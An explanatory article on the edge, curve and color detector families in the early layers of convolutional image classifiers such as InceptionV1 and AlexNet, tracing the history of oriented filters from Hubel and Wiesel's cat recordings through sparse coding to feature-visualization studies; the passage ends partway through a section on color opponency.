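# Early vision neuron families in convolutional image classifiers

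## Convolutional units and the first five layers of InceptionV1

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label, such as "Siberian husky". Many classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which pass the image through a stack of layers. Each layer consists of many small pattern detectors, or units. In the first few layers, these units fall into groups that a person can often recognize on sight. Some respond to edges at one angle, and others to places where one color meets another, short curves, patches of texture or the outline of an object. In *Zoom In*, an essay that argued for studying networks unit by unit, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) used "family" for units of one layer that respond to slight variants of a single pattern, such as one curve in many orientations.

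Much of the detailed knowledge about these families comes from InceptionV1, which *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced under the name GoogLeNet. It won the 2014 ImageNet classification contest with a top-5 error of 6.67%, which means that the right label was missing from its five highest-scoring labels for about one photograph in fifteen. That result combined the predictions of seven copies of the network over many crops of each picture. A single copy with a single crop had an error of 10.07%. Later classifiers are more accurate, but InceptionV1 has only about 10,000 units, few enough for people to examine one at a time, and it is still a standard network to study. For example, *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) analyzes its later layers.

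### Images, filters and channels

A digital color image is three grids of numbers, which give the amount of red, green and blue (RGB) at each pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 255. Each grid is a channel. InceptionV1 takes images of 224 × 224 pixels, so its input is 150,528 numbers.

A filter, or kernel, is a small grid of weights. To apply it at one position, the network multiplies each weight by the number underneath it and adds up the products. It then shifts the filter and repeats the sum with the same weights until it has covered the whole image. This operation is convolution. Here is a 3 × 3 filter for vertical edges, with two patches of a gray image to try it on:

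```
   filter          edge patch         flat patch
 -1   0   1       20   20  200      200  200  200
 -1   0   1       20   20  200      200  200  200
 -1   0   1       20   20  200      200  200  200
```

On the edge patch, which is dark on the left and bright on the right, each row gives (−1 × 20) + (0 × 20) + (1 × 200) = 180, and the three rows add up to 540. On the flat patch, each row gives −200 + 0 + 200 = 0, so the total is 0. A flat patch of any other brightness also gives 0, because the weights sum to zero.

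The same arithmetic shows why the filter is selective for orientation. A horizontal edge, with two dark rows above a bright one, gives 0 because the left and right pixels in each row cancel. A diagonal edge, with rows of 20, 20, 200, then 20, 200, 200, then 200, 200, 200, gives 180 + 180 + 0 = 360, a weaker response than the vertical edge produces. A vertical edge with the bright side on the left gives −540.

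After the sum, a unit adds its own bias, a constant, and then applies the rectified linear function, or ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged. With a bias of zero, the unit in the example responds to a dark-to-bright edge but outputs zero for a bright-to-dark one, so detecting both requires a second unit with the signs reversed. Without the ReLU, two convolutions in a row would amount to a single larger convolution, so stacking layers would not expand what the network could compute.

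The responses of one unit at all positions form a grid, which is one output channel of the layer. A unit therefore means the whole channel, with the same weights applied at every position in the image. A layer with 64 units produces 64 channels, and each filter in the next layer extends through all of them. A filter in the first layer of InceptionV1 covers 7 × 7 pixels in three color channels, so it has 147 weights. A 3 × 3 filter over 64 channels has 576 weights.

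Two operations shrink the grids in deeper layers. A convolution with a stride of 2 moves its filter two positions at a time, so its output has half the height and width of its input. Max pooling keeps only a channel's largest response within each small neighborhood, usually 3 × 3 positions in InceptionV1. Pooling with a stride of 2 also halves the grid's height and width, and it makes later layers less sensitive to a pattern's exact position.

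### Spatial frequency and the Gabor formula

Spatial frequency is the rate at which brightness or color alternates across an image. Stripes that repeat every four pixels have a frequency of 0.25 cycles per pixel, and the finest pattern a pixel grid can hold, alternating light and dark pixels, has a frequency of 0.5. Fur and gravel contain much more high-frequency detail than a clear sky or an out-of-focus background. In practice, filter size limits how well a unit can distinguish low frequencies. A window seven pixels wide holds only a quarter of a cycle of a pattern that repeats every 28 pixels, and within that window the pattern is hard to distinguish from a gentle slope in brightness.

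Many first-layer filters resemble a function named after the physicist Dennis Gabor, a wave that fades out with distance from its center:

g(x, y) = exp(−(x′² + γ²y′²) / (2σ²)) × cos(2πx′/λ + ψ)

with x′ = x cos θ + y sin θ and y′ = −x sin θ + y cos θ.

Here x and y are the horizontal and vertical distances from the center of the filter, and g is the weight at that point. The angle θ (theta) rotates the coordinates so that x′ runs across the stripes and y′ runs along them. At θ = 0 the stripes are vertical. The wavelength λ (lambda) is the distance from one bright stripe to the next, and 1/λ is the spatial frequency. The phase ψ (psi) shifts the stripes sideways within a Gaussian window. At ψ = 0 a bright stripe sits in the middle with a dark one on either side, at 90° or −90° the middle becomes an edge, and adding 180° swaps light and dark. The exponential factor is the window, which fades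 from its center in a bell shape of width σ (sigma). The window's proportions depend on γ (gamma), and a value below 1 stretches it along the stripes.

The hand-made filter above fits this formula, except that it has no fade. With θ = 0, λ = 4 pixels and ψ = −90°, the cosine takes the values −1, 0 and 1 at x = −1, 0 and 1.

### How training sets the weights

InceptionV1 learned all of its filters during training. Szegedy and colleagues contrasted it on this point with an earlier model based on primate visual cortex, which used fixed Gabor filters of several sizes.

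The network was trained on ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs. The contest version has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories, some as similar as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog. Training starts from arbitrary weights. For each photograph in a batch, the network assigns a probability to every category. A formula called the loss turns the results into a single number that is large when the right label got a low probability. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the right label's probability, which is 4.6 if that probability is 1% and 0.1 if it is 90%. Calculus then yields the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the cycle repeats over the whole collection many times.

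The training labels name objects and breeds, not edges, colors or curves, so any edge filter in the first layer arose because it helped later layers separate the categories. The gradient has to pass back through every layer to reach the first, and the designers worried that too little of it would get there in a network 22 layers deep. They attached two small extra classifiers partway up the network, added the classifiers' losses to the total loss with a weight of 0.3 during training, and removed them afterwards.

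### From conv2d0 to mixed3b

Later papers on the network's units call its first five layers conv2d0, conv2d1, conv2d2, mixed3a and mixed3b. The kernel sizes, strides and grid sizes below follow Szegedy and colleagues' architecture table.

| Layer | Kernel / stride | Output grid | Units | Largest receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 7 × 7 / 2 | 112 × 112 | 64 | 7 pixels |
| max pooling | 3 × 3 / 2 | 56 × 56 | – | 11 |
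| conv2d1 | 1 × 1 / 1 | 56 × 56 | 64 | 11 |
| conv2d2 | 3 × 3 / 1 | 56 × 56 | 192 | 19 |
| max pooling | 3 × 3 / 2 | 28 × 28 | – | 27 |
| mixed3a | 1 × 1, 3 × 3, 5 × 5 and pooling, in parallel | 28 × 28 | 256 | 59 |
| mixed3b | the same | 28 × 28 | 480 | 91 |

The five layers have 1,056 units, roughly a tenth of the network. Another pooling step follows mixed3b and halves the grid to 14 × 14. The original table lists conv2d1 and conv2d2 in a single row and treats conv2d1's 64 units as preparation for the 3 × 3 convolution that follows. Each 1 × 1 filter in conv2d1 covers one position, so it can combine the 64 channels below it but cannot detect new spatial arrangements. Combining channels is still enough to produce some interesting units.

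The last column gives the receptive field, the region of the image that can affect a unit at a given position. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derived a formula for its width. The width starts at 1, and each layer adds its kernel width minus one, multiplied by the product of the strides of all earlier layers. For conv2d0 this gives 1 + 6 = 7 pixels. The first pooling step adds 2 × 2, bringing the width to 11, conv2d1 adds nothing, and conv2d2 adds 2 × 4, for 19. The second pooling step brings the width to 27 and leaves neighboring grid positions eight pixels apart in the image, so the 5 × 5 filters in the last two layers each add 4 × 8 = 32, giving widths of 59 and 91.

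These widths are upper limits. Pixels near the center of a receptive field can influence the unit through many more paths than pixels at the edge. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) found in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that influence falls off as a Gaussian, and that only a fraction of the theoretical field has a real effect. Even the full 91 pixels is less than half the width of the input, so units this early can respond to a stretch of outline or a patch of fur but not to a whole dog that fills the frame.

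The two "mixed" layers are Inception modules, the design that gave the network its name. Each module passes its input through four parallel branches: a 1 × 1 convolution, a 3 × 3 convolution, a 5 × 5 convolution, and a 3 × 3 max pooling followed by a 1 × 1 convolution. It then stacks the resulting channels into one output. The design was meant to process the image at several scales at once and let the next layer use all of them. The four branches contribute 64, 128, 32 and 32 units in mixed3a, and 128, 192, 96 and 64 in mixed3b. Units in the same layer can therefore have receptive fields of different sizes, which in mixed3a range from 27 pixels in the 1 × 1 branch to 59 in the 5 × 5 branch.

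Large filters over many channels need many weights. A 5 × 5 filter applied directly to the 192 channels below mixed3a would need 4,800 weights, and 32 such filters would need 153,600. InceptionV1 therefore first reduces the 192 channels to 16 with a 1 × 1 convolution, called a bottleneck. The bottleneck has 3,072 weights and the 5 × 5 filters after it have 12,800, about a tenth as many in total as without the bottleneck. The 3 × 3 branch also has a bottleneck, with 96 channels in mixed3a and 128 in mixed3b. The count of 1,056 excludes the bottleneck channels inside the modules.

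The branches matter for the neuron families as well as for the amount of computation. In *Branch Specialization*, Voss and colleagues (2021) found that related units tend to gather in the same branch, most visibly in the small 5 × 5 branches. Bozoukov reported the same tendency in the 5 × 5 branches of the next five modules.

### Tools for studying a unit

Feature visualization reverses training by keeping the network's weights fixed and changing the pixels of an image. Starting from random noise, a program follows the gradient to adjust the image until a chosen unit responds strongly. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, showed that without constraints the result is mostly high-frequency noise, and that slightly shifting, rotating and rescaling the image at random between steps helps suppress it. They also showed that a single image can mislead. For one unit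 in mixed4a, the layer after mixed3b, a single image suggested the tops of dogs' heads, but a set of deliberately varied images suggested fur texture in general.

Dataset examples are the real photographs, or crops of them, that excite a unit most. They show what the unit responds to in practice, but they don't distinguish the cause of the response from things that often appear with it. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) collected the strongest examples for one unit in mixed3b. Many were clocks, but further tests showed that the unit responds to the curve of the rim. They also sampled images that excited the unit weakly or not at all, because a list of top examples leaves those out.

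A tuning curve plots a unit's response while the experimenter varies one property of the stimulus, such as its orientation. The method and some of the stimuli come from neuroscience. For example, *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* describes an experiment that showed a network 362 shapes used in earlier recordings of brain cells. Drawn stimuli give exact control over angle, size and color, but they look unlike anything in the training set.

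Reading weights means inspecting the filters themselves. This is easy in conv2d0, where the weights apply to red, green and blue, so each filter can be printed as a small color picture. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) explains that in later layers the weights between one input channel and one output channel still form a small grid, but the grid means little until one knows what the input unit detects. When there is a bottleneck between two layers, researchers usually multiply the weights into and out of it and read the product, known as expanded weights.

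With these tools, researchers at OpenAI sorted all 1,056 units into families in 2020. They left open what each family responds to, how the weights of one layer build it from the units below, why training on the names of objects produces edge and color filters, and when in training those filters appear. It was also an open question whether the same families form in networks with other designs or training images, and in the visual systems of animals, where biologists had found oriented edge detectors long before anyone trained a classifier. Single units may also be the wrong thing to sort, since some are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated patterns. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) looks for features in these same early layers among combinations of units, which may give a clearer account than single units do.

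## Oriented filters from animal vision to the first large classifiers, 1959–2014

Researchers first recorded cells tuned to oriented edges in the late 1950s. By the late 1990s, theorists could derive similar filters from the statistics of photographs. The pattern was therefore familiar when the first large classifiers developed such filters in 2012, although the training method was new.

### Simple and complex cells

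In the early 1950s Stephen Kuffler mapped the cells that carry signals out of a cat's eye by shining small spots of light on the retina. Each cell had a round receptive field, with a center where light excited the cell and a surrounding ring where light inhibited it, or the reverse. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel then tried spots on cells in the striate cortex, or V1, the first visual area of the cerebral cortex, but the cells did not respond. According to *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this research, in 1958 they inserted a slide with a black dot into their instrument and a cell "went off like a machine gun". The cell was responding to the faint shadow of the slide's edge moving across the retina, not to the dot.

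For *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex* (1959), Hubel and Wiesel anesthetized 24 cats, immobilized their eyes and lowered a fine tungsten electrode into the cortex to record the impulses of one cell at a time. They recorded from several hundred cells and studied 45 closely, for two to nine hours each, marking on paper where a spot of light raised the cell's firing rate and where it lowered it. The two kinds of region lay side by side instead of in rings, often as a long, narrow strip with an opposing region on either side.

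One cell responded strongly to a vertical slit of light measuring 1° by 8° of the visual field. It did not respond to the same slit turned horizontal, or to a round spot 8° across that covered the whole receptive field. The map explains all three results. A vertical slit fills the excitatory strip and misses the inhibitory flanks, while a horizontal slit covers a little of the strip and more of the flanks. A large spot covers both regions, so excitation and inhibition cancel. A convolutional filter whose weights sum to zero does not respond to a uniform patch for the same reason.

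Three years later, in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1962) sorted 303 cells from 40 cats into two classes and called 233 of them simple. A simple cell's receptive field had separate excitatory and inhibitory regions. The effects of light added up within each region, the two kinds of region opposed each other, and a map of the regions predicted the cell's response to other shapes. Turning a slit of light by more than 5° to 10° from the preferred angle usually weakened the response greatly or abolished it. Preferred angles covered the full range, and none was clearly more common than the others.

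The other 70 cells were complex. They also required a particular orientation, but maps made with spots of light did not predict their responses. One complex cell had a receptive field about 16° long. A vertical edge with its bright side on the left excited the cell anywhere in that field, and the mirror-image edge inhibited it. A fixed arrangement of excitatory and inhibitory regions could not produce this behavior, because moving the edge would shift light from one region to the other. The counts are approximate because Hubel and Wiesel had studied 117 of the simple cells mainly with moving stimuli, and noted that some might have shown complex properties on further testing.

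To explain both classes, Hubel and Wiesel proposed a hierarchy. Signals from the eye reach V1 through the lateral geniculate nucleus, whose cells have round receptive fields like those in the retina. In this hierarchy, several geniculate cells whose fields lie in a row excite one simple cell, giving it a long excitatory strip. A complex cell pools several simple cells that share an orientation but have staggered receptive fields, so an edge at that orientation anywhere in the combined area excites at least one of them.

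They called the scheme tentative. They could not record from a cortical cell and then examine each of its inputs, so the evidence was indirect. Each type of complex cell they described had a counterpart among the simple cells, with the same preference for slits, edges or dark bars. They also found that simple and complex cells with the same preferred orientation sat together in narrow columns running down through the cortex, so the cells connected in the scheme were close to each other.

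Cells become more selective at the first step of this hierarchy and less selective at the second, where complex cells still prefer a particular orientation but are less sensitive to a stimulus's exact position. Convolution with an oriented filter, followed by max pooling, has a similar effect.

### Gabor filters and the energy model

Hubel and Wiesel described receptive fields with hand-drawn maps. In the 1980s John Daugman proposed the two-dimensional Gabor function, a wave under a Gaussian window, as a formula for the receptive fields of simple cells. He argued from the trade-off between locating a pattern precisely, which requires a narrow window, and measuring its spatial frequency precisely, which requires a wide one. The product of the spreads in horizontal position, vertical position and the two corresponding frequencies is at least 1/(16π²). A cosine Gabor filter and its sine partner,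 treated as a pair, reach that minimum.

In 1987, Judson Jones and Larry Palmer tested the Gabor formula against recordings from cats. *Toward a Biologically Plausible Model of LGN-V1 Pathways Based on Efficient Coding* cites their work as evidence that Gabor functions describe orientation-tuned simple cells well. It also notes that some simple cells in every layer of V1 have no preferred orientation, so the formula covers only part of the population.

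A single Gabor filter cannot model a complex cell, because its output depends on phase, the position of the light and dark stripes within the window. Edward Adelson and James Bergen published a solution in 1985, in a model of motion perception. Their energy model applies two filters that share an orientation and frequency but differ in phase by a quarter of a cycle, squares both outputs and adds them:

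E = (Σ g₀ I)² + (Σ g₉₀ I)²

Here I is the image patch, g₀ and g₉₀ are the two filters, and each sum runs over the pixels. A simpler example uses one dimension and no Gaussian window. The stripes repeat every four pixels, and the two filters are (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1). The pixel values below give brightness relative to the average.

| Shift of the stripes | Pixel values | First filter | Second filter | Energy |
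|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10, 0, −10, 0 | 20 | 0 | 400 |
| 1/8 cycle | 7.1, 7.1, −7.1, −7.1 | 14.1 | 14.1 | 400 |
| 1/4 cycle | 0, 10, 0, −10 | 0 | 20 | 400 |
| 1/2 cycle | −10, 0, 10, 0 | −20 | 0 | 400 |

Each filter's output swings between −20 and 20 as the stripes move, but the energy stays the same because the outputs vary as a cosine and a sine, and cos² + sin² = 1 at every phase. The energy still depends on orientation and spatial frequency, because both filters respond weakly to stripes that don't match them in both.

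The last row also shows how the energy model differs from Hubel and Wiesel's scheme. Swapping light and dark leaves the energy unchanged, but a cell that pools simple cells of a single type, all with the bright side on the left, would still distinguish an edge from its mirror image. Reproducing the energy model with cells or units that cannot have negative outputs requires four of them, at phases of 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. Each squared output in the formula is then the sum of the squared responses of two units 180° apart, only one of which is active at a time.

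### Efficient coding and whitening

These models describe what V1 cells compute but not why. Horace Barlow had suggested in 1961 that the early stages of sensory systems recode their input to reduce redundancy, the part of a signal that is predictable from the rest. Photographs are highly redundant because neighboring pixels usually have similar brightness, so a code that sends every pixel's value in full repeats much of the same information.

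In the early 1990s Joseph Atick and Norman Redlich turned this idea into a quantitative account of the retina. The amplitude of the waves that make up a natural image falls roughly in proportion to 1/f, where f is spatial frequency. A wave with 20 cycles across the picture therefore has about a tenth of the amplitude of one with two cycles. A whitening filter, whose gain rises in proportion to f, makes all frequencies equally strong and so removes the correlation between neighboring outputs. But at the highest frequencies the signal is weak and this filter would mainly amplify noise, so Atick and Redlich's filters reduce the gain there.

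A filter of this kind later served as a preprocessing step in a model of V1, which the next part of this section describes. Its gain was

R(f) = f exp(−(f/f₀)⁴), with f₀ = 200 cycles per picture.

The gain rises until about 141 cycles per picture and then falls steeply. It depends on frequency but not on direction, so the corresponding filter in the image is round, with a center and an opposing surround. Whitening therefore explains the round receptive fields that Kuffler found well. *A biologically plausible learning rule for the Infomax on recurrent neural networks* cites Atick for the view that the retina and the lateral geniculate nucleus do similar processing before signals reach V1.

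Whitening does not explain the oriented fields in V1, for two reasons. The first is that infinitely many sets of filters whiten image patches, and whitening gives no reason to prefer a set with localized, oriented filters. Let x be an image patch written as a list of pixel values, and let C be the matrix of covariances between pixels. A set of filters W whitens the patches if W C Wᵀ = I, the identity matrix, which means that every output has a variance of 1 and no two outputs are correlated. Applying any rotation Q to the outputs gives new filters QW that satisfy the same condition, because Q W C Wᵀ Qᵀ = Q Qᵀ = I.

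The second reason is that correlations between pairs of pixels contain no information about phase. A sharp edge is a sum of waves of many frequencies that line up at one place. Shuffling their phases destroys the edge but leaves the strength of each frequency, and hence the pairwise correlations, unchanged. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, demonstrated the problem with a picture of squiggly lines. They measured the joint statistics of pixel pairs up to eight pixels apart and generated a new image with similar statistics, but it contained no lines. When they used the statistics of 3 × 3 blocks, the new image had short oriented strokes.

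Principal component analysis has the same limitation. It finds uncorrelated patterns and ranks them by how much of the variation between patches each explains. On natural images it produces waves that extend across the whole patch, and most look nothing like the receptive fields of cortical cells. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, pointed out that noise with the same frequency content but random phases yields components that look identical.

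### Sparse codes and independent components

Olshausen and Field looked for a code in which any one image needs only a few active elements out of a large set. They modeled a patch I(x, y) as a weighted sum of patterns φᵢ(x, y), with a coefficient aᵢ for the amount of each pattern, and minimized

E = Σₓ,ᵧ [I(x, y) − Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)]² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σᵢ).

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the patch and the weighted sum. The second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by the constant λ. σᵢ is a scale for each coefficient, and S can be |x|, log(1 + x²) or −exp(−x²), all of which gave similar results. During training, the program holds the patterns fixed and finds the coefficients that minimize E for each patch. After many patches, it adjusts the patterns slightly by gradient descent, then repeats both steps.

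The penalty can separate filter sets that whitening treats as equivalent. Suppose images contain two features, A and B, that appear rarely, independently and equally often in light and dark versions. Filters matched to A and B give the outputs (1, 0) when only A is present. Rotating the filter pair by 45° changes these outputs to (0.71, 0.71). Both pairs have uncorrelated outputs of equal variance, so both satisfy the whitening condition. With S = |x|, however, the penalty is 1 for the matched pair and 1.41 for the rotated pair. In natural images, short stretches of edge are features of this kind. Representing one edge with waves that span the patch takes many coefficients, while a single localized pattern at the right angle can represent most of it.

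Olshausen and Field trained 192 patterns on patches of 16 × 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American Northwest, using about 400,000 patch presentations. Each photograph was 512 × 512 pixels, and they had already whitened it with the filter above. Almost all of the resulting patterns were localized, oriented and limited to a band of frequencies. The average bandwidth was 1.1 octaves, where an octave is a doubling of frequency, and the average pattern was 1.3 times as long as it was wide. The figures for simple cells were about 1.5 octaves and a ratio of about 2, so the match was reasonable but inexact.

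The localized, oriented patterns depended on the photographs as well as on the penalty. Olshausen and Field showed this by running the program on artificial images. When they built the images from a few isolated pixels, the program learned single pixels, and when they built them from a few gratings that filled the patch, it learned gratings.

Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, reached a similar result with a different objective. Independent component analysis looks for filters whose outputs are statistically independent, so that knowing one output reveals nothing about another. This is a stronger condition than zero correlation. In the example above, the rotated filters are uncorrelated, but a nonzero output from one makes a nonzero output from the other likely. The method adjusts the filters to maximize the information their outputs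 carry about the image, with no explicit reconstruction term or sparsity penalty.

In an earlier conference paper, Bell and Sejnowski (1996) compared the learned filters with principal components and with round, zero-phase whitening filters. The independent-component filters included Gabor-like ones, and their outputs were sparser than those of the other two types, meaning they were close to zero most of the time and occasionally large. The paper opens with a question from Barlow, "Why do we have edge detectors?" Barlow's answer was that edges are "suspicious coincidences", groups of pixels that change together far more often than they would by chance. Independent component analysis gives that idea a mathematical form, since a filter that captures the whole coincidence leaves less for the other outputs to repeat.

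Neither result fully explained V1. Olshausen and Field left direction selectivity and the responses of complex cells as open problems. Later models made progress on complex cells. In *Statistical model of natural stimuli predicts edge-like pooling of spatial frequency channels* (2005), Hyvärinen, Gutmann and Hoyer started from the view that sparsity or independence produces both simple-cell and complex-cell receptive fields. However, according to *Ideal Binocular Disparity Detectors Learned Using Independent Subspace Analysis*, Dario Ringach found important differences between the learned filters and the receptive fields of macaque simple cells.

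### AlexNet's first layer

Convolutional networks developed alongside this work. Kunihiko Fukushima's neocognitron of 1980 alternated layers modeled on simple and complex cells, and in 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a convolutional network by gradient descent to read handwritten digits. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) introduced AlexNet, the first convolutional network to win the ImageNet contest. AlexNet had five convolutional layers, three fully connected layers and 60 million weights. Five copies combined had a top-5 error of 16.4%, compared with 26.2% for the best entry without a convolutional network.

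AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, applied with a stride of 4 pixels. Each covers 11 × 11 pixels in three color channels, so it has 363 weights. After training, many of the filters resembled Gabor filters at various orientations and frequencies, and others were colored blobs. Unlike the sparse-coding objective, AlexNet's classification loss had no penalty on unit activity and no reconstruction error. AlexNet also used color images, whereas the sparse-coding experiments had used grayscale images.

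The network was too large for the memory of one graphics processor (GPU), so Krizhevsky and colleagues split each layer evenly between two. The 48 first-layer filters on the first GPU became largely color-agnostic, meaning that they responded to light and dark patterns whatever the color, while the 48 on the second became largely color-specific. This split appeared in every training run, whatever the random starting weights, although either GPU could end up with the color-specific filters.

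Both halves received the full color image, so the input did not force this division. However, the second layer on each GPU took input only from first-layer units on that GPU. Related filters were therefore more useful to the next layer if they were on the same GPU. In InceptionV1, related filters also tend to group together within parallel branches.

### Zeiler and Fergus's view of the layers

To study the layers after the first, Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, traced a unit's response back to the pixels that caused it. They ran a photograph through the network, kept one response in a layer and set all the others to zero. They then reversed max pooling by putting each value back where the maximum had been, applied the ReLU, and ran the same filters in transposed form, repeating these steps until they reached the image. The resulting picture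 shows the structure in the photograph that excited the unit.

For a random selection of units in layers 2 to 5, Zeiler and Fergus displayed the nine strongest responses in this way, next to the image patches that caused them. Units in layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colors. Units in layer 3 responded to textures, such as mesh, and to text. Layer 4 had units for dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 had units for whole objects in different poses. The recorded pooling positions come from the photograph, so some of the detail in each picture reflects that photograph more than the unit. Showing nine examples side by side helps because it reveals what they have in common.

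They also measured how much each layer's response changed when they slightly shifted, rotated or resized an image. The first layer's output changed dramatically and the top layer's much less. In this respect first-layer units resemble simple cells, which respond only when an edge is in the right place.

The pictures showed two faults in AlexNet. Its first-layer filters covered very high and very low spatial frequencies but few in between, and its second layer showed aliasing, false patterns that appear when samples are too far apart. With a stride of 4, the first layer takes one sample every four pixels, so it can accurately represent only patterns that repeat every eight pixels or more. If stripes repeat every four pixels, every sample lands at the same point in the pattern, and the stripes look like a flat surface.

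Zeiler and Fergus reduced the filters to 7 × 7 pixels and the stride to 2. They also found that a few first-layer filters came to dominate the rest, and fixed this by scaling back any filter whose root-mean-square weight exceeded 0.1. The new first layer had more distinctive filters and fewer "dead" ones. A single network's top-5 validation error fell from 18.1% for their copy of AlexNet to 16.5%. The new network also dropped the split between two GPUs and used a stride of 2 in the second layer, so the better first-layer filters may not account for the whole gain. InceptionV1's first layer has the same filter size and stride.

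Another test measured how much each layer contributes to recognizing new kinds of images. Zeiler and Fergus kept the layers trained on ImageNet fixed and attached a simple linear classifier at different depths, using Caltech-101, a set of about 9,000 photographs. With 30 training images per category, accuracy was 44.8% on the output of layer 1, 66.2% on layer 2 and 86.2% on layer 5. A full network trained from scratch on the same images reached only 46.5%. The features were useful beyond ImageNet, but the experiment did not show at which depth they became specific to ImageNet's categories.

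### How far each layer transfers

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues investigated that question experimentally in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014). They defined a layer's features as general to the extent that features learned on one task also work for another. To create two tasks, they randomly split ImageNet's 1,000 categories into two sets of 500. Each set had about 645,000 images, and they trained an eight-layer network similar to AlexNet on each.

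For each n from 1 to 7, they then copied the first n layers of a trained network into a new one, gave the remaining layers random weights, and trained the new network on task B. They froze the copied layers in some versions and let them continue to learn in others. As a control, they also copied layers from a network that had already trained on B. Without this control, a drop in accuracy could have occurred either because A's features did not suit B or because retraining only the upper layers was difficult.

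| Source of the copied layers | Copied layers during retraining | Accuracy compared with a network trained normally on B |
|---|---|---|
| B | frozen | equal for n = 1 and 2; lower for 3 to 6, especially 4 and 5; nearly equal for 7 |
| B | still learning | about equal for every n |
| A | frozen | almost equal for n = 1 and 2; slightly lower for 3; clearly lower for 4 to 7 |
| A | still learning | higher, by 1.6 percentage points on average |

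The normally trained networks classified 62.5% of test images correctly. Freezing the first one or two layers from the other task barely reduced accuracy, so Yosinski and colleagues concluded that both layers were general, at least between these two tasks. The control showed that much of the drop in accuracy in the middle of the network occurred because units in neighboring layers had adapted to each other during training, and the upper layers could not relearn that arrangement on their own. This problem faded in layers 6 and 7, where most of the remaining drop came from features specific to task A.

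The last row of the table shows that, surprisingly, features from another task improved accuracy even though B had plenty of images and the whole network continued to learn. Longer training does not explain the gain, because the networks that started from B's own layers trained for just as long and did not improve in the same way.

Randomly chosen halves of ImageNet are similar because both contain several kinds of cat, so the team made a harder split between 551 categories of mostly man-made things and 449 categories of natural ones. With seven frozen layers, accuracy fell by 25 percentage points, compared with 8 for the random split. How well features transfer depends on how similar the two tasks are, and differences between the tasks affect the upper layers most.

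Yosinski and colleagues also replaced the first n layers with fixed random filters. Kevin Jarrett and colleagues had earlier found that random filters worked almost as well as trained ones in small networks on Caltech-101. In the larger network, accuracy fell quickly with one or two random layers and was close to chance with three or more. Yosinski and colleagues cautioned that random filters might have worked better with other settings, but the result suggests that the trained first-layer filters contributed something that the architecture alone did not.

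By 2014, many researchers regarded Gabor filters and color blobs as the normal result of training a first layer on natural images. Yosinski and colleagues wrote that these features appeared with different datasets and objectives, including classification, density modeling and sparse coding. They were so common that researchers who didn't find them suspected poorly chosen settings or a software bug. This may have made the pattern look more universal than it was, since people tend to correct a suspected bug before they publish.

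Researchers generally accepted that the first layer was general and that later layers became gradually more specific to the training task. The transfer experiment supported this view, but it tested whether one network could use another's features, and a network can do that even if it would have learned different filters itself. It also scored whole layers rather than individual units. Zeiler and Fergus had shown individual units beyond the first layer, but only a random sample, so it was still unclear how many units in a layer detected edges, colors, textures or features that had no name.

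## Color units in trained classifiers, 2017–2020

Between 2017 and 2020, several groups measured how many units in trained classifiers depend on color and which colors activate those units most. Their estimates of the share of color units in the first layer range from about 7% to about half, mostly because the groups defined "color unit" differently.

### How a filter compares colors

If a first-layer filter has the same weights for red, green and blue, its output depends only on the sum of the three values at each pixel, so the filter ignores color. A blue pixel with values (0, 0, 200) has the same effect on the output as a dark yellow one with values (100, 100, 0).

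If the weights differ between channels, the filter can set one color against another. With weights of −0.5 for red, −0.5 for green and 1 for blue, the blue pixel gives 200, the yellow pixel gives −100 and any gray pixel gives 0. *Normative theory of visual receptive fields* uses the same comparison with the signs reversed. Applying it with opposite signs on the left and right produces a detector for blue–yellow edges:

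```
          left   middle   right
red        0.5     0      -0.5
green      0.5     0      -0.5
blue      -1       0       1
```

A row of pixels with yellow on the left and blue on the right gives 100 + 200 = 300. A row of uniform blue gives −200 + 200 = 0. The table below compares this filter's output before the ReLU with those of three other filters, using the same blue and yellow and a white of (200, 200, 200). The brightness filter averages the three channels at each pixel, while the other filters apply the blue–yellow comparison. Every filter then multiplies the results by the position weights in brackets and adds them up.

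| Filter | Black, black, white | All blue | All yellow | Yellow, yellow, blue | Yellow, blue, yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness edge (−1, 0, 1) | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue–yellow patch (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 600 | −300 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue–yellow edge (−1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 300 | 0 |
| Blue center, yellow surround (−0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −150 | 300 |

### Single and double opponency

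In physiology, a cell is opponent if some stimuli excite it and others of the same kind inhibit it. According to *Cortical Double-Opponent Cells in Color Perception*, single-opponent cells add up color signals over an area and respond to large patches of one color, as the blue–yellow patch filter above does. Double-opponent cells compare colors at different places, so they respond to color patterns, as the last two filters do.

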